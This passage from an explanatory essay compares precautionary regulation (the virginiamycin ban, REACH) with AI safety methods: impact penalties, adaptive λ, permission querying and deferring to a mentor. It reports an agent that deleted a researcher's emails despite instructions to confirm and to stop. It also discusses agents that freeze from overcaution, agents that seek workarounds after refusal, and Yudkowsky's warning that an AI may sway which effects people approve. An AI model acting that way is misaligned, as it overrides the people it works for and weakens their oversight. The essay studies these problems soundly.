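The court's treatment of the ban's drawbacks is less convincing. All parties agreed that farmers could produce meat without growth promoters, though perhaps at a higher price, and the four remaining antibiotics could replace virginiamycin for almost all animals. Pfizer also argued that the ban would increase pollution. The court answered that farming methods, not the ban, pollute the soil, and that the problem required other measures. By the same reasoning, people switching to dirtier wells would not count as an effect of a strict arsenic limit. Judges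 may have good reasons to leave such comparisons to politicians, but this answer is an example of what Sunstein calls system neglect.

Pfizer's complaint of unequal treatment also failed. The company pointed out that the EU tolerated tobacco and still allowed other antibiotics in feed. The court replied that those antibiotics were not used in human medicine and were not known to cause resistance to drugs that were. It added that even if the EU had wrongly spared other products, the ban on virginiamycin would still be lawful. A company can therefore do little in court about a government's failure to treat other risks with the same caution.

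### Review without a deadline

The Council described its ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. Pfizer argued that the Council should have waited for the results of a monitoring programme and for a scientific report due the following spring. The court found that the law did not require research to be finished before a decision.

A few months' delay might have mattered little, but a regulator who always waits for the next study never acts. The opposite danger is that an interim ban becomes permanent. The European Commission ties review to scientific progress instead of a date, so if nobody does the research, the evidence stays inconclusive and the ban stays in force. World trade rules on food safety and animal and plant health are somewhat stricter, requiring a government that acts on insufficient evidence to look for more and to review its measure within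 a reasonable time.

Randall suggests a way to make review more likely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants a precaution to produce evidence as well as protection, and would accept weaker evidence of a threat if the precaution is likely to produce more evidence. For example, a regulator could have banned virginiamycin in some regions first and compared resistance there with resistance elsewhere. That would have left some people exposed for longer, which is a serious drawback when the harm may be irreversible.

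### Steel's two tests

Steel divides proportionality into two more exact tests. Under his consistency test, the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. The Commission instead uses "consistency" to mean treating similar risks alike. Under Steel's efficiency test, the regulator should choose the least costly precaution that passes the first test.

Steel states each version of the precautionary principle in the form "if a threat meets this harm condition, and we know this much about it, take this precaution". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have the regulator first pick a safety target and count any failure to meet it as harm. The regulator would then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

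Suppose the aim is to keep farming from making a medically useful antibiotic ineffective. If any conceivable threat is enough to trigger precaution, the rule forbids both virginiamycin in feed and a ban on it. Growth promoters reportedly prevent some animal diseases, so without them farmers might give more antibiotics to sick animals, which could conceivably create resistance as well. If the rule instead requires experimental evidence of a threat, the rat study and others like it count against using virginiamycin in feed. The rule then allows the ban, as long as no similar evidence exists about the extra treatment of sick animals. A higher standard, such as proof, would also give consistent advice, but resistance could spread while scientists looked for proof.

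Efficiency then limits how much the regulator bans. Banning all eight antibiotics would have cost farmers more than banning four, so it would have been justified only if the smaller ban missed the target.

Steel's procedure resolves Sunstein's contradiction when the evidence is stronger on one side. It helps less when a regulator must choose between approving a medicine quickly and approving it slowly, because there is good evidence that people can die either way. If the evidence for one of these threats meets a given standard, so does the evidence for the other. The regulator can restore consistency by changing the target, such as to minimizing total deaths, but would then be doing ordinary risk–risk analysis.

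An impact penalty easily passes the consistency test, because it scores options instead of forbidding them. The efficiency test is harder to pass, because the designer has to find the lowest λ that reliably prevents the damage. A higher λ may also prevent useful work. For the mopping robot, the lowest value would be just above 0.4, but that figure rests on estimates, and a small error in them could lead the robot to break the vase. A sensible designer would set λ at 1 or 2 and accept that in other rooms the robot might skip some jobs it could have done safely.

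### Two ways to think about λ

Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as expressing how far the designer thinks the stated reward may be wrong. A designer who was sure that the reward included everything important would set λ to 0. A designer who had thought only about the floor, and was sending the robot into a house full of vases, would set λ high. Lindner and colleagues offer a related statistical interpretation, in which the penalty represents the designer's prior beliefs and λ determines how far the agent may depart from them.

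This interpretation gives designers a reason to review λ, because their distrust of the reward function should rise or fall as they see what agents do with it. But a single λ applies to the whole reward, even if designers trust some parts more than others. It also has to convert units, because the reward might be in points and the deviation in kilograms of waste. So a λ of 4 doesn't mean twice as much distrust as a λ of 2, and a value that worked in one environment may be useless in the next.

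Lindner and colleagues also describe λ as the price of a constraint. Suppose a robot that uses *x* litres of detergent earns 12*x* − *x*² points. Without a penalty, it uses 6 litres, which earns the most points. Its designer wants it to use no more than 4. At 4 litres, a little more detergent earns about 4 points per litre, so a penalty of 4 points per litre removes any reason to use more. The total becomes 8*x* − *x*², which is highest at 4 litres. Economists and mathematicians call this penalty rate a Lagrange multiplier.

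This makes λ easier to choose, because a designer may know how much detergent is too much without knowing what λ should be. But the equivalence can fail when the agent has only a few plans to choose from. In the earlier example, no value of λ made the agent choose the careful plan. A limit of 10 units of impact would have done so by ruling out the reckless plan, which had an impact of 11.

Even when a good λ exists, the designer has to find it. Turner and colleagues found that lowering λ from a high value apparently worked in their gridworlds. But fixed steps can skip the safe range, and Lindner and colleagues add that other common tuning methods can miss it too. Halving λ each time, for example, works if the top of the range is at least twice the bottom. But if the range runs from 2 to 3.5, a designer who starts at 15 tries 7.5, 3.75 and then 1.875, and misses it.

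This mistake does no damage in a simulator, because the designer can go back and try 2.8, but in a real house the designer learns that 1.875 was too low when the vase breaks. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect designers to test an agent in increasingly realistic environments. A trading program, for instance, can run on historical prices and then on deliberately extreme ones. Moving the agent into the real world still carries some risk, and the right λ may change afterwards.

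### Adjusting λ after every action

Another approach is to keep adjusting λ while the agent works. Lekeufack and colleagues proposed a rule for this in 2024, which they call conformal decision theory. As Overman and Bayati describe it, the designer chooses a target rate of failure. After each action the agent receives a loss between 0 and 1, and λ changes as follows:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target rate)

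The step size η determines how fast λ moves. Suppose η is 0.1, the target is 0.05, and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. One failure raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. Each safe step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. Nineteen safe steps therefore cancel one failure, so λ stays level when the agent fails once in 20 steps, which is the target rate.

The rule comes with a guarantee that, in the long run, the average loss will be no higher than the target. The proof needs no assumption about which situations the agent meets, and holds even if an opponent chooses them. The main idea is simple. If we add up all the changes in λ over *T* steps and rearrange, we get

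total loss = target rate × *T* + (final λ − starting λ) / η

Suppose λ starts at 0 and the agent stops failing whenever λ is 2 or more. Then λ stays below 2.095, because each failure happens while λ is below 2 and adds only 0.095. The final term is therefore at most 20.95, so the agent can fail at most 70 times in 1,000 steps, compared with a target of 50, and at most 520 times in 10,000, compared with a target of 500. The maximum excess is 20 failures in both cases, so it adds less to the failure rate over the longer run.

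Overman and Bayati use this rule to set λ for their AUP-style penalty and report that their agents' failure rates came close to the targets.

The rule first stops the mopping robot from freezing, then leads it to cause some damage. Suppose λ starts at 5, the robot faces the same spill in every round, and someone replaces any vase it breaks.

| Rounds | λ | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 or so | falls from 5 to 4 | Stands still |
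| Next 720 or so | falls from 4 to 0.4 | Mops, going round the vase |
| After that | moves between about 0.4 and 0.5 | Mops, breaking a vase once in 20 rounds |

The rule lowers λ after every round without a breakage, including rounds in which the robot does nothing, so nobody has to notice that the robot is frozen. But it keeps lowering λ while the robot is working well, and stops only when vases begin to break. With any fixed λ between 0.4 and 4, the robot would have broken none. The designer can prevent these breakages by setting a floor for λ, such as 1. The guarantee still holds, because a floor can only raise λ, but the designer has to know roughly where the safe range is.

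With a target of zero, safe rounds leave λ unchanged and each failure raises it by 0.1. If λ starts at 0, the robot breaks four or five vases and none after that. But if a loose floorboard occasionally makes the robot knock over a vase even when it is careful, each accident raises λ permanently, and after about 40 of them the robot stands still for good. The Commission and the court rejected zero risk as a standard for regulators for a similar reason.

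### Harm that comes only once

The guarantee depends on the agent being what Overman and Bayati call "eventually safe", meaning that at a high enough λ it falls back on something that causes little or no harm. A cleaning robot can do this by standing still, but an agent driving on a motorway cannot if its null action is to let go of the wheel. After a near-collision, the rule would raise λ and the agent would steer less, which would cause more near-collisions and raise λ again.

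The agent also has to learn quickly when it has failed. If damage becomes visible only after 1,000 steps, the rule may already have lowered λ by as much as 5, enough to eliminate a penalty that had kept the robot standing still. Antibiotic resistance is this kind of harm because it can spread for years before a patient fails to recover.

A third limit is that the rule raises λ only after a failure, so it works only if the agent and the people around it can survive failures. A target failure rate of 5 per cent may be reasonable for misfiled emails. But meeting an average over many steps doesn't protect people from a disaster that could happen only once, and raising λ by 0.095 afterwards is too late for those it kills.

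Changing the numbers doesn't solve this. Because the loss can't exceed 1, a designer might count a catastrophe as 1 and a broken vase as 0.001. The agent could then break a vase at every step and stay far below the 5 per cent target, so λ would keep falling. The designer could instead lower the target to one in a million. But with η at 0.1, λ would fall so slowly that a robot frozen at λ = 5 would take 10 million steps to reach λ = 4. The rule therefore suits frequent harm that people can repair. For catastrophes, an agent needs another protection in place before the first failure.

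Regulatory review has the same limit if regulators wait for accidents before they tighten a rule, but they can act earlier on evidence about how a harm could happen. The Council relied on laboratory work, the study on rats and reports from several countries and international bodies, without evidence of an epidemic of resistant infections. For another of the banned antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, it relied on what scientists knew about similar drugs, and the court accepted this too. A designer can do something similar by counting near misses as failures, though the guarantee would then cover the rate of near misses and not the catastrophe itself.

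Under the Commission's guidelines, a ban stays in place until research justifies changing it, whereas the updating rule makes the agent a little bolder after every step without news. The guidelines are safer when the feared harm is irreversible, but they are also more likely to leave a useless ban in force for decades. A regulator could combine the two by letting milder restrictions lapse on a set date unless someone renews them, while keeping bans on activities that risk irreversible harm until the evidence changes.

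When regulators consider relaxing a precaution against a rare catastrophe, their position is closer to the agent's. A long period without an accident may be weak evidence of safety. If a plant has run for 30 years without a severe accident, and the yearly chance of one has stayed the same, its record rules out only a chance above roughly 10 per cent a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Most people living nearby would find a yearly chance of 1 per cent unacceptable, but about three in four plants with that risk would also have a clean record after 30 years.

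## Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to act

A fourth remedy changes who has to do the persuading, whereas the earlier ones change how a regulator or designer weighs risks. It requires a company to produce evidence that its product is safe enough before selling it, so the government doesn't have to prove danger to stop the sale. The equivalent for an AI agent is to ask a person before making a large or unfamiliar change.

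### A presumption that evidence can overturn

Sachs, an American law professor, defends the strong precautionary principle. He would have the law restrict an activity by default when it poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists don't fully understand the threat. The company behind the activity could then overturn the restriction with evidence. Sachs thinks the rule is workable only if it is limited to serious threats, a condition the Wingspread statement leaves out. The default restriction can be milder than a ban, such as a warning label or a limit on where the activity takes place.

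Much of American law already puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. Drug companies, airport operators and doctors all need permission before they start. Licensing doctors keeps untrained people from performing surgery, but it also limits the number of doctors. When Sachs wrote in 2011, official figures showed that 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals, and that those areas needed another 16,643 primary care doctors. Patients may therefore die with or without licensing, as in Sunstein's drug example, yet all fifty states require it.

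The example shows that lawmakers can adopt such a presumption without being paralysed, but not that they have weighed the risks correctly. The presumption avoids Sunstein's contradiction because it applies to the person who wants to practise medicine, not to the state that keeps her out. The state doesn't have to justify refusing permission, much as an AI incurs no penalty for the null action. Patients in areas with too few doctors count only if the law provides for them separately.

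Sachs replies that laws often make exceptions. The American drug regulator has three faster approval routes for important new medicines. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, bans the insecticide DDT but lets countries register to keep using it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Exceptions like these deal well with trade-offs that lawmakers foresee, but they don't help with side effects that nobody has thought of.

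He also accuses the critics of causing a paralysis of their own. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk. Courts took this to mean that the agency had to work out the costs and benefits of both its proposed restriction and a series of milder ones. It could not gather that much information, and failed to take even asbestos off the market. (Congress removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome restriction in 2016.) Sachs doubts that regulators could do much better with Sunstein's arsenic example, since they would have to estimate how many people would switch to private wells and how dirty each well was.

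Missing evidence counts against whichever side has to supply it. If the government must prove harm, untested chemicals stay on sale, but useful ones may be kept off the market if companies must prove safety. Shifting the burden to companies makes the most sense when they can find out whether a product is safe more cheaply than the government can, as is usually the case with their own products.

### No data, no market

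REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, puts much of the burden of proof on companies. As adopted in 2006, it requires any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The company must supply data on the substance's properties and uses, with more tests for larger quantities. A company that has not registered such a substance may not make or sell it in the EU, a rule the law calls "No data, no market".

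After registering, a company may go ahead without the agency's approval if the agency raises no objection within three weeks. The agency first checks whether the file is complete, not whether the data are good.

REACH is stricter about substances "of very high concern", such as some that cause cancer or accumulate in living things. Sachs explains that it sets a sunset date for such a substance, after which companies may not market it without authorisation. To get authorisation, a company can show, among other things, that the social and economic benefits exceed the costs. It also has to analyse whether less hazardous substitutes exist.

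Suppose a manufacturer uses a carcinogenic coating to stop aircraft parts from corroding. It would have to estimate the harm to its workers, explain what would happen to the parts without the coating, and say why other coatings won't work. This is the risk–risk analysis that Sunstein wants, except that the manufacturer carries it out. The manufacturer knows its production process better than any official, but it has a reason to overlook a substitute that would work, so the agency still needs people who can tell when an application is wrong.

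Sachs accepts that this is expensive. Reviewing applications may take staff with doctorates, and the cost of applying can keep smaller competitors out. He would reserve the procedure for serious threats and leave chainsaws and skydiving to insurance and the courts. The procedure also doesn't work for epidemics or natural disasters, because they have no proponent to bear the burden of proof. He praises REACH for its design rather than its results, since the law was only four years old when he wrote and had little record to judge.

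The effect of a delay depends on what the law allows in the meantime. A company that applies for authorisation early enough, normally at least 18 months before the sunset date, may keep using the substance until the European Commission decides. A slow decision therefore prolongs workers' exposure, whereas the drug lag harms patients who are waiting for treatment, even though the company bears the burden of proof in both cases.

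### Asking about the carpet

Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), gave a simulated robot a similar presumption. The robot sorts everything it could change into things it may change, things it must leave alone and things it isn't sure it may change. It treats the last group as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would dirty. Slower routes require opening a door and perhaps moving a box, which might contain something fragile. The user knows what is in the boxes, but the robot doesn't.

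Asking about every object would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its route. It plans the best route assuming everything is allowed. Then it assumes the user forbids some of what that route changes, plans again, and repeats this until it has the best route for every relevant combination of answers. If none of these routes touches an object, the robot doesn't need to ask about it. In the example, this is true of one box and one door.

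If the robot can ask only once, and only about a few objects, it uses minimax regret to choose which ones. This is the rule by which the dying lake should be treated. In an invented example, the robot already knows a safe route that takes 12 minutes. The carpet route takes 5 minutes and a route past a movable box takes 7, but the robot can ask about only one of the two objects.

| Question | Only carpet allowed | Only box allowed | Both allowed | Largest regret |
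|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Box | 12 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |

The robot asks about the carpet, because the most it can lose by doing so is the 5 minutes it would have saved by asking about the box. As with the lake, the choice doesn't depend on probabilities, so the robot would ask the same question even if the user almost certainly minded about the carpet and not about the box.

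Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. It found better questions than a simpler method that added one promising route at a time, especially when the robot could ask about several carpets and many of them mattered. Its drawback is the amount of calculation, because in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each relevant object. Ten objects give about 1,000 combinations, and 30 give about a billion. A robot could take shortcuts that made its questions less useful, but it would be no less safe, because it would still need permission for whatever it changed.

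If the robot knows no safe route, it could obey every restriction by standing still, which would be safe but useless. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) therefore have it keep asking until it either finds a safe route or proves that none exists and tells the user so.

Suppose both routes go through a closed door, after which the robot must either cross a carpet or move a box. There is a 50 per cent chance that it is allowed to open the door, and a 60 per cent chance each for the carpet and the box. If it asks about the likeliest permissions first, starting with the carpet or the box, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the door, it needs only 1.7, because half the time the answer is "no", which rules out both routes.

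This is a good answer to freezing, because the robot stands still only after looking for a permitted way to do the job. But it relies on the user understanding the question. Someone who lets the robot open a door may not realise that it will leave the door open and let the cat out. The 2018 paper suggests adding a category for things the robot may change if it puts them back.

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could instead choose its questions by using an impact measure to list the large effects of its plan in order of size. Its operators could then decide which effects to allow. The measure would not have to tell good effects from bad ones, which impact penalties struggle to do. If a plan to cure cancer would also raise the world's population, the operators could approve that effect. However, the measure would have to include every effect they would consider large.

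The butterfly problem then takes a new form, since an AI that counts every change in the weather won't be paralyzed but will give its operators a list of effects that is too long to read. Yudkowsky also warned that an AI may have a reason to influence which effects people approve, because each approval makes its task easier.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that decides when to defer to a mentor, either a person or an existing program that people already trust.

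The agent keeps a set of models of how the world might work, each with a probability. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a level β. It then judges every plan by its worst result under any of the selected models and chooses the plan whose worst result is best. This is maximin with the least likely models left out. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.

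| Model of the world | Probability | Reward for familiar plan | Reward for new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan works well | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| New plan works fairly well | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New plan ends in disaster | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |

With β at 80 per cent, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the new plan, because that plan's worst reward under them is 0.8. With β at 95 per cent, it considers all three and chooses the familiar plan. An agent that maximized its average reward would choose the new plan, which averages 0.78.

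At each step, the agent also estimates the reward the mentor would earn, using models drawn at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor choose the action if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if all of the agent's plans have a worst-case reward of zero.

Their main theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until the event happens, the agent's observations fit both worlds equally well, so the agent can't rule out the imaginary one. If β is high enough, the imaginary world stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either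 chooses another plan or lets the mentor decide.

Let *w* be the probability that the agent gives the correct model at the start, and *c* the probability of the imaginary world divided by that of the correct one. The chance that the agent ever causes the event first, by its own choice, is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

For example, with *w* at 0.01 and *c* at 0.001, keeping this chance below 1 per cent requires a β of 99.99999 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act alone for a while would raise *w*. If *w* rose to 0.5, a β of 99.9995 per cent would be enough. But watching the mentor doesn't change *c*, so the agent must remain very pessimistic about events it initially considers improbable.

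The theorem assumes that the agent's set of models includes the correct one and the imaginary world for each event the theorem covers. The result on performance also requires a correct model of the mentor. The agent avoids a catastrophe only if the mentor does. With a realistic set of models, the calculation is far too large for any computer, so Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

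Unlike an agent with an impact penalty, this agent has no null action. It judges doing nothing by its worst case, as it does any other plan. When every plan might end in disaster, the agent asks for help, whereas the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein describes forbids every plan, including doing nothing.

The agent is also reluctant to cause unprecedented events that people would welcome. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the first cure to the mentor. And because the guarantee covers only events that have never happened before, it no longer protects against the agent deleting a customer's records once the mentor has done so by mistake.

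Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor approaches zero. At first, many models are plausible, so the agent's worst cases are bad and the mentor looks much better. As the agent learns from the mentor's choices and their results, the models it still considers plausible come to make accurate predictions about the plans it follows. Its performance then becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and it has little to gain by asking. However, the proof doesn't bound how long this takes, so we don't know how many requests the mentor would have to answer.

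### People who approve without reading

Many current agents ask a person before they run a command or change a file. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions, in which Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But telling an agent to ask doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her real emails anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

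According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

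The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of these requests by default.

Independent evidence supports this. Before an experiment for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of the 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

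Asking a user for approval can take more time than it saves if she is inattentive. Suppose one action in 100 would cause 10 hours of damage, and reading a request takes a minute. If the user catches every dangerous action, each request prevents 6 minutes of damage on average. If she catches 13.6 per cent, each request prevents about 49 seconds of damage, and if she catches 5 per cent, it prevents 18 seconds, both less than the minute she spends reading. She can read faster, but then she will probably catch even fewer dangerous actions.

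Asking less often may help, depending on how the agent does it. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions that participants blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Their total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably shorter.

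They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were left to make most of the decisions later. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The groups differed in several ways, and the study can't show which difference made people more permissive.

Users appear to review whole plans more carefully than individual requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some may simply prefer another plan, but they are evidently reading what they reject. Asking users to approve a whole plan at once also fits Stefánsson's point that many small risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

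### Who does the proving

When AI agents ask for permission to act, they usually offer no evidence. Under REACH, a company has to pay for tests, describe the risks and look for substitutes. An agent can just display a line of code and a button, which shifts the burden of proof to the user, who has to work out what the code would do.

A closer equivalent of REACH would require the agent to state what it will change, whether the user can undo the change and what safer alternatives it considered. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends showing whether a user can recover from an action and asking for extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. The agent would still write its own application, as a chemical company does. A chemicals agency can employ specialists to check the company's claims, but the user may have handed over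 the task because she doesn't understand it.

Applying to a regulator also costs money, which discourages companies from applying for everything they can think of. An agent can ask questions without penalty unless its designer adds one. Zhang and colleagues' limit on the number of questions has a similar effect to an application fee, because it forces the robot to choose the questions that matter most.

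Refusing permission may not prevent the harm either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to do the job after a user says no. This helps if the other way is safer. A company that loses permission to use one chemical may likewise switch to a similar, untested one, so Sachs would require basic safety data on substitutes too. An agent's designer could make each refusal cover the effect, such as deleting the records, as well as the command.

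### When nobody answers

A regulator with too many requests tends to keep products off the market, as in the drug lag, while a user with too many tends to let harmful actions through. If an agency can review 10 applications a year and receives 12, the backlog grows by 2 a year, and after ten years a new applicant has to wait about two years. A user who can read 10 requests an hour and receives 12 usually approves some unread rather than let a backlog hold up her own work.

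An agent that must ask permission can still freeze when the user is away. Suppose it finds at six in the evening that a company's servers need an urgent security update, which it is not allowed to install without permission. If the user replies at nine the next morning, the servers have been exposed for 15 hours. The agent has caused no side effects, but an attacker may have done a great deal of damage. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem only because its mentor is always available to take the next action.

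A designer therefore has to decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody replies. The agent could wait, as the maker of a new medicine must. It could go ahead after a fixed time, as a company may after registering a chemical under REACH. Or it could pass the question to somebody else on duty. This costs more, but it is often the best choice when both acting and waiting could do serious harm.

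If the user can easily undo an action, the agent can take it and report it afterwards. If the action is irreversible and waiting does little harm, the agent should wait. The security update is harder because installing it might break the servers and not installing it might let in an attacker, so the designer still has to compare the two risks. An agent driving on a motorway needs advance permission to brake, because even a colleague on duty would answer too late.
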